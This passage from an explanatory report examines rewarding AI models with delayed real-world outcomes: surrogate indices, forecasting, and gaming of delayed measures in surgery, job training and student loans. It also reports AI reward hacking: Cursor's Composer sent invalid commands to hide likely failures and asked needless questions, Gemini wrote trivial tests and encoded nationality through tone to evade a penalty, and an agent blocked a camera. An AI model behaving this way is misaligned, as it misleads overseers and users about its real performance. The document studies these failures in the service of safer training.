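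Another surrogate can help. Suppose the school also gives a short quiz without AI, and past records show that

predicted exam gain = 0.1 × practice gain + 0.8 × quiz gain

If the assistant raises practice scores by 10 and lowers quiz scores by 5, the index predicts 1 − 4 = −3 marks, which is right. Athey and colleagues recommend several surrogates for this reason, and mention that using several tests can reduce the problem of teaching to the test. Their other example is a misleading advertisement that gets many clicks but no sales. An index based only on clicks would give it a high score, and adding time spent on the seller's website would make the index more accurate.

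Predictions can also fail when a change affects some people differently from others. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a "surrogate paradox" in which early use of a service goes up while more customers leave. Suppose 80 devoted users each make two more visits a month and 20 wavering users each make one fewer. Average visits rise by 1.4, but more customers leave, because the devoted users would have stayed anyway and some of the wavering users now quit.

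### How well the index has worked

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find jobs. In the Riverside trial, researchers followed 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 outside it for nine years. The programme raised the share in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points over that time. Athey and colleagues built the index from the records of 13,725 people in three other places, then tried to predict the Riverside result from Riverside's early data alone.

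| Early data used | Average effect so far | Index's prediction for nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 1 year | 11.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After 18 months the index was close to the true figure of 6.4, while the effect measured by then was nearly twice the lasting effect. Many companies would use that early effect as their estimate, perhaps multiplied by a fixed factor. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on industry practice, calls such an estimate an "autosurrogate". But the index had been far too low at three months, and without the nine-year results, nobody could have known that 18 months would be long enough.

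The prediction depends mostly on the surrogacy assumption. Without it, the 18-month data would be consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Athey and colleagues could check the assumption because they had data for the full nine years. Once they accounted for the first 18 months, being in the programme made no clear difference to later work, as the assumption requires. The old and new records did not match as well, since people in Riverside worked slightly less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early record, but the prediction was still nearly right.

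Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of indices that have already predicted long-term results correctly. A company could do this with its own experiments. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) tested the method on 200 Netflix experiments and concluded that running more, shorter tests was probably worth the loss of reliability. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), an index based on more than a month of data gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. Targeting by early revenue alone did not detectably improve on the business's existing approach.

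An AI company would be in a harder position than Netflix, which has subscriptions and revenue in its own records. To build the index, the AI company would first have to follow some users for the full period to learn outcomes its records don't contain, such as exam results or the state of a user's marriage, with all the costs of real follow-up.

### Updating the forecast as results come in

An index is usually calculated only after a fixed set of early measurements is complete, but Spotify updates its predictions every day. It wants to recommend podcasts that people will still be listening to two months later, and a new podcast has no two-month record. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns from the data collected so far.

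The method starts with complete 60-day records of older podcasts, which show how listening in the first days relates to listening later. For a new podcast, it begins with a forecast based on similar podcasts and an estimate of the forecast's uncertainty. Each day it compares the listening so far with the older records, adjusts the forecast and reduces the uncertainty. For 200 podcasts that Zhang and colleagues had kept out of the training data, the forecasts were fairly accurate after about ten days.

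Spotify then ranks podcasts by

score = chance that the user tries it × expected days of listening if they do

A podcast that 10% of people try and then play on 5 days scores 0.5. One that only 5% try but play on 20 days scores 1, so Spotify ranks it higher. A system that rewarded only the first click would rank the first podcast higher.

In simulations with real listening data, Zhang and colleagues compared this method with two simpler ones. A system that used only whether people came back the next day kept making poor recommendations, however long it ran. One that used only full results did about as badly for the first 60 days and then improved. This method, with its daily forecasts, did nearly as well as an imaginary system that had all 60 days of data at once. But without what it had learned from older podcasts, it did no better than the system that used only full results.

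They also prove a limit on how much the system loses by recommending the wrong podcast. For podcasts of one type, early information multiplies that limit by e^(−V), where V measures how much the early listening reveals about the final result. If it reveals nothing, V is 0 and the system does no better than if it had waited. If V is 1, the limit falls to 37% of what it would have been.

Spotify tested the method for two months in an experiment involving hundreds of millions of users. The comparison group got recommendations from a system that also aimed at 60-day listening but waited for complete results. The daily forecasts increased long-term listening per recommendation by more than 50% for newly released podcasts, and minutes of listening rose by more than 10% across all podcasts. Slightly fewer people tried what Spotify recommended, so a company that judged the two systems by first clicks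 would have kept the one that led to less listening.

This is strong evidence that early signals can replace much of a wait, at least when each day's result counts towards the final total. Someone who listens on day 5 has already added to their 60-day score. The benefits of help with algebra or a career don't build up so visibly, and the assistant may get no feedback between the conversation and the exam. Two months of listening also shows only that a podcast holds people's attention, which doesn't mean it does them any good.

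### When training makes the predictor worse

Unlike Spotify's podcasts, which don't change to suit the forecasting system, an AI model in training changes to suit its reward, so a predictor that is accurate at the start may become less accurate as training goes on. Lin, Wang and colleagues measured this in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (October 2026).

Researchers were training a model, Qwen3.8-27B, to propose better ways of training other language models. Testing one proposal means training a model with it, which can take 45 hours on an expensive chip. They estimated that testing 25,600 proposals would cost over $16 million. Instead, they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol the results of 100 real experiments, had it predict how much each proposal would help, and used the predictions as the reward.

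Lin and colleagues then ran some of the proposals to see how often the predictor had picked the better of two. Early in training it was right 72% of the time, but by step 128 it was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance. The predictor hadn't changed. Training had steered Qwen towards proposals that the predictor overrated, and among those, the proposal with the higher score was usually the worse one.

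One change to the training of a model family called NanoChat shows how this happened. The predictor predicted it would help, with scores between +0.7 and +1.25, but the real result was −1.46. Because the predictor never received that result, it kept rewarding the change. By step 64, the change appeared in 79% of Qwen's proposals for NanoChat, up from 30%.

To correct this, Lin and colleagues kept giving the predictor real results. In the main version of the project, they paused training three times, ran the proposals that the predictor rated highest, and added the outcomes to the records available to it. This took 100 further experiments. After the first pause, the harmful NanoChat change fell to 8% of proposals. With a fourth pause, the predictor was still right 61% of the time at step 128. Its overestimate of the average reward also shrank, while the fixed predictor's had grown sharply.

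The choice of proposals to test made a large difference. The table shows the average real improvement on new tasks, in thousandths of a bit per byte (a measure of how well a model predicts text). All three versions used 200 real experiments in total.

| How the researchers chose the 100 extra experiments | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Current proposals that the predictor rated highest | 17.1 |
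| Random experiments, all added before training | 14.8 |
| Current proposals chosen at random | 10.8 |

Testing the top-rated proposals works well because training is about to reinforce them. If the predictor overrates a proposal that still gets a low score, the mistake does little damage. However, on new NanoChat tasks, the trained model's proposals still made things slightly worse on average.

A company that used hindsight simulation could do the same with its simulator. It would follow up with some of the users whose advice the simulator had rated highest, give the simulator their real outcomes, and continue training. A random sample of users would be less likely to reveal the simulator errors that the assistant was learning to exploit.

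Correcting the simulator against real results again takes time. Lin and colleagues got theirs within hours or days, and each result was a single, undisputed number. If an assistant's advice takes a school term to show its effect, three rounds of correction would take a year. The company could shorten each round by checking the simulator against an early measurement, such as a quiz a week later, but it would have to trust the surrogacy assumption as well as the simulator.

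## How could a delayed measure be gamed?

A company that waits for real outcomes avoids a simulator's errors, but its assistant can still affect which outcomes count and when. Federal and state governments in the US have long judged colleges, surgeons and job-training centres by later results, and some of those judged improved their results without giving people better help. Training could lead an AI assistant to do the same in five ways. It could take on only easy cases, delay failures until after the measurement, or prepare people only for the later test. It could also change how people judge its help, or make them dependent on it if return visits count as success.

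### Choosing easy cases

Surgeons can lower the death rate among their patients by operating better or by operating on healthier people. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards showing how many patients died after heart bypass surgery at each hospital. By the end of 1992, the report cards also showed deaths for each surgeon. Several studies of New York's records found that the quality of care then improved dramatically.

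But those death rates cover only people who have the operation. Suppose 100 patients need a bypass. The operation carries a 2% risk of death for 80 of them and a 10% risk for the other 20, who are severely ill and would face a 20% risk without it. If surgeons operate on everyone, an average of 3.6 patients die (1.6 + 2). If they turn away the severely ill, the published death rate falls from 3.6% to 2%, but the average number of deaths rises to 5.6 (1.6 + 4).

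Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, avoided this problem by also following elderly patients admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little choice about whom they admit. Using national records from 1987 to 1994, the researchers compared the changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. Surgeons in the two states did more bypasses, but shifted them towards healthier patients. Spending rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sicker ones.

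The report cards also did some good. *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, a summary of the study by the NBER, an American economics research organisation, reports that a larger share of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for them. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the harm outweighed the benefit, at least in the short run. Their conclusion assumes that nothing else changed heart care in those two states at the same time. They also cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates, though other surveys found little effect.

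Both states had tried to prevent this through risk adjustment, which corrects death rates for how ill the patients were. Dranove and colleagues give three reasons this may not be enough. First, a surgeon who examines a patient knows more than the records show, so two patients may both be recorded as diabetic though one is far sicker. Second, poor surgeons have an especially strong reason to avoid sick patients. If skill matters most in difficult cases, a poor surgeon who sticks to easy ones will look almost as good as an excellent one. Third, even a correct adjustment is right only on average, and a few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation.

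Job-training centres faced a similar temptation. From the 1980s until 2000, the Job Training Partnership Act funded training for disadvantaged Americans. Centres could earn extra money if enough of their trainees had jobs and good wages when they left the programme or, under later rules, 13 weeks afterwards. Because these measures didn't show how much the training had helped, a centre could do well by enrolling people who would have found work anyway, a practice economists call cream skimming.

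In *The Performance of Performance Standards*, Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011) checked whether the trainees who did best on the official measures were also those who gained most from training. At 16 centres, a lottery had given some applicants access to training and barred others for 18 months, so the difference between them showed what the training achieved. The researchers sorted the applicants into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education and recent work, then compared each group's results on the official measures with its gains.

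No official measure explained more than about 12% of the differences in gains from the training. Among women, groups that earned $1 more an hour on leaving gained $578 less from the training over 18 months, though the standard error was $304, so this could be chance. Noise in the estimated gains would weaken any link, but the measures taken 13 weeks after people left usually predicted the gains even less well than those taken when they left. Waiting didn't solve the problem, because people who never needed the help can also do well later.

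Cream skimming seems to have done less harm here than in heart surgery. Good results had so little to do with gains that centres that picked promising applicants chose people who benefited about as much as anyone else. Heckman and colleagues think critics overstated the problem, and point out that eligibility rules and people's own choices also determined who took part. Koning and Heinrich (2013) found something similar when job-placement contracts went from paying partly to entirely by results. Providers chose easier clients, but this had little effect on outcomes. The new contracts seemed to get more of the readily employable clients into jobs, but the jobs didn't last any longer.

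An AI coding model has already learned ways to avoid hard cases. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its model Composer partly on real users' responses to its work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that the company turns these responses into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and can release a new version every five hours. Users usually respond within an hour, but the two faults Cursor found could also affect much slower measures.

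The first involved commands that Composer sends to other software, for example to read a file. Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid command, so Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then never counted. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid commands as failures.

The second fault was harder to spot, because asking a question is often the right thing to do. Composer began asking for clarification when an edit was risky, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0. An edit with a 40% chance of success then scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so asking a question scores better even if the user's request was clear. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

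Holding back can also be an improvement. Jain reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that a new version of Cursor's autocomplete made 21% fewer suggestions, and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers gave it the same opportunities as before, they accepted about as many suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss. But the acceptance rate could also rise because an assistant avoids difficult work, so a company also has to look at how much useful help people got.

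Random assignment stops an assistant from starting with easier users. But the company has to count everyone it assigned, including people who got a refusal or gave up. Otherwise, the assistant can still improve its results by losing users with hard cases. Heckman and colleagues faced this problem in the job-training experiment, where 41% of the men and 37% of the women who won access never enrolled. They compared everyone who had access with everyone who didn't, then divided the difference by the share of people with access who enrolled. If access raised average earnings by $600 and 60% enrolled, the gain per trainee would be $600 / 0.6 = $1,000, assuming access had no effect on those who didn't enroll.

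This works well for comparing two finished assistants, but it gives less protection during training, when a model can still learn to avoid the difficult tasks it receives.

### Pushing failure past the measurement date

American colleges can lose access to federal student aid if their former students' loan default rate is at least 30% for three years running, or above 40% in one year. The Department of Education counts only defaults in the first three years of repayment, and a loan is in default when payments are 360 days late.

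Borrowers in difficulty can ask for forbearance, which lets them postpone payments while interest builds up. Someone who spends two and a half years in forbearance and then pays nothing won't default until about three and a half years after repayment began, which is too late to be counted in the college's default rate.

GAO's *Federal Student Loans* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit office, examined nine consultants that colleges had hired to keep their default rates down. Five of them, serving about 800 colleges, sometimes encouraged forbearance when other options, such as payments linked to income, might have been better. Four sent borrowers a forbearance form they hadn't asked for and no other application. Another offered gift cards to people who postponed their payments. Eight of the nine had no client that paid them to contact struggling borrowers after the three years ended.

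The table shows what happened to borrowers who began repaying in the 2013 financial year.

| Time in forbearance during the first three years | Defaulted within the three years |
|---|---|
| None | 20.3% |
| Less than 18 months | 8.7% |
| 18 months or more | 1.7% |

In the fourth year, 9.4% of the last group defaulted. Forbearance had probably only delayed default for many of them. A borrower with a typical $30,000 loan who spends all three years in forbearance pays an extra $6,742 in interest. The share of borrowers who spent at least 18 months in forbearance rose from 10% in the 2009 group to 20% in the 2013 group.

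GAO also recalculated the default rates without the long-term forbearance borrowers who hadn't defaulted, and the number of colleges at or above 30% rose from 35 to 300. That probably exaggerates the problem, because leaving out only people who didn't default is bound to raise the rate, and some of them would have kept up their payments without forbearance. The surge in defaults in the fourth year is better evidence. GAO suggested changing the law as early as 1999, but according to GAO, Congress still hadn't done so by February 2026.

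Job-training centres delayed recording failures. A centre had up to 90 days after training ended to report whether a trainee had a job, so it could report a success on the day someone found work and leave everyone else until day 90. Courty and Marschke (2004) studied this practice in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*. According to the summary in Heckman and colleagues' book, the delay raised the reported employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%, although the trainees were no better at finding work.

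Centres also moved failures from one year to the next. If a centre has reported N people, of whom E have jobs, and its target is a share S, the number of unemployed people it can still report without missing the target is

E / S − N

If a centre has 130 of 200 people in work and a target of 60%, it can report another 130 / 0.6 − 200 = 16.7 unemployed people before it falls below the target. A centre with 30 unemployed people waiting to be reported would therefore report 16 this year and keep 14 for the next. A centre certain to miss its target would report all 30 at once, since further failures could do it no more harm. The centres' records fit this pattern.

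Courty and Marschke found that manipulating the dates also harmed the training, so the government could not solve the problem just by allowing for it when reading the figures. Centres were more likely to cut training short in June, when the accounting year ended. People who trained in June gained less in earnings, as did people at the centres that manipulated the dates most.

When the government moved the measurement to three months after people left, some centres seem to have responded with what Heckman and colleagues call "quick fixes". For instance, they might give someone a transport allowance to keep them in work until the day of the measurement.

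An AI assistant could also game a delayed measure. If a company counted a support case as solved when the customer didn't reopen it within seven days, training might favour telling customers that the repair takes ten days to work. If the company judged a coding assistant by the number of errors in a program's first week, the assistant might learn to write programs that hide their error messages.

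Measuring on several dates makes a delayed measure harder to game, and unpredictable dates make it harder still. If an assistant's trick hides every failure for 30 days, a check on day 14 will never find one. If the company instead checks each user on a random day between 1 and 90, it will find about two-thirds of the failures. This works only if the checks continue for longer than the trick does. Later checks also reach fewer users and make the company wait longer for results.

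Another option is a measure that doesn't improve when people wait. The Department of Education also publishes a repayment rate, the share of borrowers who aren't in default and have paid off at least a dollar of the original loan. GAO found that at the 364 colleges whose default rates had fallen most, the share of borrowers in long-term forbearance had doubled and the repayment rate had fallen by half. But a borrower on a low income can make every payment due under an income-linked plan without reducing the loan, so the repayment rate counts some people who have done nothing wrong as failures.

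### Preparing people for the test and nothing else

A later test can be gamed even if everybody takes it on the right day. Heckman and colleagues' book describes what happened after Chicago introduced a policy in 1996–97 that held its schools accountable for test results. Maths and reading scores rose sharply. But teachers also spent less time on science and social studies, which mattered less under the policy, placed more children in special education, and held more children back a year.

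Suppose an AI tutor has to teach 20 topics, and the company tests pupils on the same five topics every time. A tutor that drills only those five might get its pupils to 100% while they learn nothing else. A tutor that teaches all 20 moderately well might get its pupils to 60%. If the company instead picks five topics at random for each test, the first tutor's pupils will average 25% and the second's will still average 60%.

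Fresh questions make a test harder to prepare for, but the new test may be harder or easier than the last. In *Pay for Percentile* (2012), the economists Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal propose rewarding teachers according to how their pupils rank against similar pupils who took the same test. A ranking doesn't require this year's test to be as hard as last year's, so the questions can be completely new. An AI company that randomly assigns pupils to two tutors can also avoid the problem by giving both groups the same new test.

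New questions don't help with anything the test leaves out. In Chicago, new maths questions would have given teachers no more reason to teach science. New questions also wouldn't stop a tutor from drilling a question format if every test used the same one.

### Changing how people judge the help

An exam mark doesn't depend on what a student thinks of the tutor, but a user's second rating of an AI assistant depends on what the user thinks of the assistant. If the assistant has changed the user's beliefs or wishes since the first rating, those changes can affect the second.

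*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem mathematically. In the paper, R_θ(a) is the value of an action a, and θ (theta) stands for everything about a person that affects their judgement, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same action can have one value under today's θ and another under next month's. To add up the value of an assistant's actions over time, somebody has to decide which θ to use.

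In one of their examples, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes the idea at first, so the first exposure is worth −100 to him. But it turns him into a believer, so he values each later exposure at +100. Suppose leaving him alone is worth 0. The table shows the totals after three steps.

| Whose judgement counts | Showing Bob conspiracy theories each time | Leaving him alone |
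|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +300 | 0 |

If Bob rates each step as it happens, the AI has to make up for his initial dislike, so it benefits from influencing him only from the third step. If he rates everything at the end, it benefits after a single step. The late rating is therefore easier to game in this case. Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF already resembles the late rating, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Some of Claude's users seemed to be in Bob's position, since they had adopted false beliefs and still approved of the conversation.

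Using Bob's original judgement would protect him, but it could hold other people to views they ought to outgrow. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on what a user, Charlie, wanted when he started. If he approved of his unhealthy ways of thinking at the time, the chatbot might keep encouraging them after he would otherwise have begun to doubt them.

They compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count and find a fault in each. The most cautious rule allows an AI's behaviour only if the person would like it at least as much as having no AI, in every state of mind they could reach. In Bob's case, this means the AI can only leave him alone. The same rule could stop a teacher from making a reluctant student work hard, even if the student would be glad of it a year later.

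That student's change of mind may be a sign of good teaching, while Bob's looks like manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that we can't always tell such cases apart from the numbers alone, because the same figures can also fit a case where the influence seems desirable. Their examples are invented and very simple. They prove that each rule can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users.

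A company could reduce this risk by agreeing with users in advance on what would count as success, then checking whether they achieved it. Someone who asks for help with debt could name an amount to pay off by December. This makes it harder for an assistant to persuade people that they have succeeded when they haven't. It works less well for someone who asks for help deciding what they want, because a good conversation may change the goal.

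### Making people come back

Return visits can reward help that doesn't last, although they are easy for companies to count and people who got bad advice often leave. Suppose one AI tutor teaches a student to solve equations alone after three sessions. Another supplies the answers, and the student returns with each of 30 homework sheets. A count of visits would rate the second tutor ten times as high as the first. One of the loan consultants in GAO's report had a similar incentive. It charged colleges each time it brought a borrower's payments up to date, so it earned more when the same borrower fell behind again.

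Carroll and colleagues note that companies already train systems to increase engagement, and cite a 2023 paper on training a short-video service to retain its users. Han and colleagues came close to doing this with a chatbot, since they chose hearts partly as a sign that users would come back. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more eager to return to an AI that approved of them, so training on return visits could bring back the flattery that a delayed measure was supposed to remove.

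It is less clear that training a chatbot on return visits would make people dependent on it. The plain chatbot in the Turkish school experiment left pupils less able to work alone, which would have given them more reason to return, even though nobody had trained it to bring them back. Researchers could test this directly by training one chatbot on return visits and another on a different measure, then taking both away and comparing how well their users manage.

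A company that counts return visits could also test how well some users do without the assistant. That test only makes sense for skills people want to have. Someone who uses an assistant to translate letters from a landlord may never want to learn the language, and if they come back each month, that is a fair sign that the translations are useful.

### Is a late measure harder to game than an immediate rating?

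How a delayed measure could be gamed depends on whether it records a fact or an opinion. Flattery and false claims of success can raise an immediate rating, but they won't improve an exam mark or make a broken program run. Even a later opinion can expose some tricks. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, sensational headlines attract people at first but make them distrust the service, so taking later visits into account discourages such headlines. But a later opinion offers no protection if the assistant has permanently changed the user's mind.

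A delayed measure can be gamed through selection and timing, which matter less for a rating given on the spot. But measuring later can still improve behaviour. When the job-training programme began checking on people three months after they left, centres appeared to offer more of the intensive training that raises long-term earnings. The benefit of the later check is hard to isolate because the government also stopped judging centres on their costs at about that time. Centres then offered more classroom training in job skills, which was expensive and raised earnings least.

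Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is a bigger risk with live users than in a simulation, but also easier to catch, because people trying to finish a job will notice when the model cheats. Automatic tests provide no such check, and Cursor reports that training a later version, Composer 2.5, on large numbers of artificial tasks also led to unexpected gaming. But users can report only what they notice, and although a programmer sees a needless question at once, a borrower may take years to discover how much forbearance cost.

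A delayed measure also makes gaming slower to correct. Cursor can change a faulty reward and release a new model the same day. If a measure takes a year to arrive, a company may train several models on it before anyone discovers that the first one had learned to game it.

Heckman and colleagues' book describes a way to look for gaming without knowing in advance how people will do it. Courty and Marschke compared how closely a job-training measure followed the programme's true goal before and after centres earned money for doing well on it. If people game a measure, it should follow the goal less closely once rewards depend on it, and Courty and Marschke found some evidence that this happened. An AI company could make the same comparison if it tracked a later outcome for some time before training on it. The company would also need a separate measure of real benefit, such as a test taken without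 the AI, that it kept out of the reward.

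## Should later outcomes be the reward, or a check on it?

A company could reward the assistant for later outcomes directly, or use past outcomes to build a reward model that scores answers without waiting. Even if it keeps outcomes out of the reward, it could use them to decide what to ask raters, or only to test the finished assistant.

| Use of later outcomes | Real outcomes needed | Pressure to game the outcome |
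|---|---|---|
| Reward for each answer | Millions | Full, because every step of training favours whatever raises it |
| Data for the reward model | Hundreds to a million | Strong, and training can exploit the reward model's own errors too |
| Evidence for choosing raters' questions | Hundreds to a few thousand | Indirect, because training rewards good answers to the question |
| Test before or after release | About 780 to 12,500 per comparison | Weak, because the company only chooses among a few versions |

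Using later outcomes directly as the reward requires the most outcomes, because every answer in training needs a reward. Han and colleagues trained their chatbot for about 10,000 steps, with 128 prompts per step and four candidate answers per prompt, or roughly 5 million answers. Real outcomes also wouldn't fit this method, because a student can't take the same exam afresh after each of four explanations.

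A reward model needs fewer outcomes because it estimates the rest. Lin and colleagues' predictor started with 100 real experiments, each with a precise result. Rare signals take far more data. Han and colleagues used 100,000 messages that had received a heart, and at one heart per thousand messages, collecting that many takes about 100 million messages.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to recommendations. The ideal reward would be whether the user comes back within a set time, but nobody knows that when the system recommends an item. One model therefore predicts whether the user will open it, another predicts what they will do next, and the system calculates the reward from these predictions. Han and colleagues caution that retention and other very long-term signals can be hard to predict.

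They used retention to choose among signals instead. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. A company could similarly ask some students whether they liked an explanation and others whether they could now solve the problem alone, then compare how well the answers to each question correlate with exam results. It would need about 1,500 students per question to tell a correlation of 0.2 from one of 0.1. It would also have to check again after training, because teaching an assistant to get good answers to a question may weaken the correlation between those answers and exam results.

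Later outcomes put the least pressure on the assistant when they are used only as a test. Suppose 20% of the versions a company trains mislead users, and the test rejects 80% of those and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 100 versions, 4 misleading and 72 sound ones pass, so about 5% of the versions that pass are misleading. If the company discards each version that fails and trains another in the same way, that share stays at about 5% however many versions it trains. If it rewards the assistant for passing, training will favour any misleading behaviour that the test misses, and the share can rise. Some of that pressure returns if developers adjust the training by hand after each failure.

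The test should also measure something that the training didn't reward. Han and colleagues suggest using their model of hearts to block bad releases. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users, but the company hadn't trained any of those versions directly for hearts. A check based on hearts alone would have favoured the version that kept saying goodbye. Because the model mainly detects a positive tone, Han and colleagues recommend combining it with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

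### The case against rewarding distant results

Rewarding an AI for a distant result also rewards the steps that led to it, including steps that no judge would have approved or even understood. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) therefore proposes training an AI on one short step at a time, with approval from a judge who looks ahead. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", where myopic means short-sighted.

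They want to prevent what they call multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward through an unwanted plan that needs at least two steps to work. The difference from ordinary training lies in what counts towards the reward for the current step:

ordinary training: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA: r₁ + a₁

Here r₁ is the immediate reward for the step, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for later steps, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The judge's approval, a₁, is a forecast of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The judge makes this forecast without seeing what happens next.

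Suppose an AI writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The judge gives any correct tests a reward of 0.9, and the program earns 0.5 if the tests are thorough or 1 if they are easy. Ordinary training with no discounting (γ = 1) adds the two rewards, so easy tests lead to a total of 1.9 and thorough ones to 1.4, and the AI learns to write easy tests. MONA counts only the judge's reward when training the AI to write tests, so both kinds get 0.9 and the AI has no reason to prefer easy ones. If the judge adds even 0.05 for thoroughness, an AI trained with MONA will learn to write thorough tests.

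Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment like this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, repeating the training ten times with each method. Another language model checked whether the tests were correct, but not how much they covered. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests. It got a high reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it got less reward but wrote better programs. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told Gemini that it was a "bad programmer", which they think affected how it learned.

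Their second experiment used invented loan applications. Gemini first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Another model penalised any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, Gemini learned to signal nationality through its tone. One applicant, a teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. Gemini described these finances favourably when the applicant was Welsh, but warned of "very little disposable income" when the same applicant was English. When the researchers changed the nationalities, Gemini's decisions became much less accurate, so it had been using nationality to make them. With MONA, Gemini did about as well as is possible without using nationality,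 and changing the nationalities made little difference.

It is less clear that the penalty taught Gemini to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and Gemini still left it out and signalled it through tone. They think Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality before the training.

In the third experiment, a simple program had to push a box into a hole on a grid. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. A program that planned far ahead learned to block the camera and push in two boxes, while one trained on single steps pushed in only one. When Farquhar and colleagues made the judge's forecasts less accurate, the program had to plan further ahead to succeed. Even with quite poor forecasts, they found a planning length at which it did the task without cheating.

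MONA's main drawback is that it rules out good plans the judge can't understand. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that top players took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They didn't recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025, because they thought it was better to watch those systems for cheating and correct it. They intended MONA for much more capable systems, whose plans people might not understand.

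An imperfect judge could make that drawback worse. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect judge in the camera task with one that had learned from examples to predict good behaviour and cheating. In the best run, the AI never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with a perfect judge. Heath attributes this to too little training. The run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it doesn't show how well a learned judge would work with more training.

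### Rewarding good working as well as right answers

MONA builds on an older argument for supervising how a model works as well as what it produces. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared these two kinds of supervision on school maths problems. Models trained on final answers alone got 23.5% of answers wrong, and those trained to imitate people's worked solutions got 22.3% wrong. Checking final answers also takes less work, because nobody has to write or read the working.

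But a right answer can hide bad reasoning, which matters if a student is supposed to learn from it. Uesato and colleagues checked the working in solutions with correct final answers. They found at least one mistake in 12.4% of those from the best model trained on final answers alone, and in 3.8% of those from the best model trained on judgements of each step. These figures are rough because the raters often disagreed. The first would be 2.1% if both raters had to find a mistake, and 22.8% if only one did.

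One result is encouraging for companies that want to build a reward model from later outcomes. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only on whether final answers were right, but its scores matched people's judgements of each step more closely than the final results. Training on those scores reduced faulty working to 5.5%. However, they warn that the result may be specific to the problems they used. Bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer in arithmetic, whereas a student can pass an exam despite bad tutoring.

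Rewarding each step doesn't by itself prevent long, unwanted plans. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with Gemini, ordinary training also gave a reward for each step, but it failed because it credited the first step with the second step's reward as well.

### Where foresight and hindsight disagree

*RLHS* proposes hindsight simulation because a chatbot can make a judge too optimistic. MONA appears to recommend the opposite. Farquhar and colleagues worry that an AI can produce a good outcome score in ways nobody wants, so they think the judge should rely on a forecast.

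They partly address different faults. Flattery and false claims about a television take only one step, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA doesn't prevent them. For these they prefer other methods, such as helping judges check what an AI tells them. With the shop's product list, a judge could have caught the false claim about 8K resolution without a simulated purchase. Later results are harder to do without when nobody can look up the answer, such as which explanation of fractions a child will remember.

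The disagreement is about how much a judge's approval should depend on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues list six kinds of approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| What the approval depends on | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Whether the step fits how the judge would finish the task | Rejects plans the judge couldn't carry out |
| The judge's forecast of how useful the step will be to the AI | Rejects good steps whose value the judge can't see |
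| A forecast by someone better informed, such as a prediction market | The forecasters may expect a high reward without noticing the cheating behind it |
| A simulation in which the judge finishes the task | The AI may nudge the judge into completing a cheat |
| A simulation in which the AI finishes the task | Allows any cheat that works in the simulator |
| The real result | Gives none of MONA's protection |

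They expect that having the judge forecast how useful a step will be is the right choice in many cases. Hindsight simulation most closely resembles the simulation where the judge finishes the task, because a simulated customer acts on the chatbot's advice.

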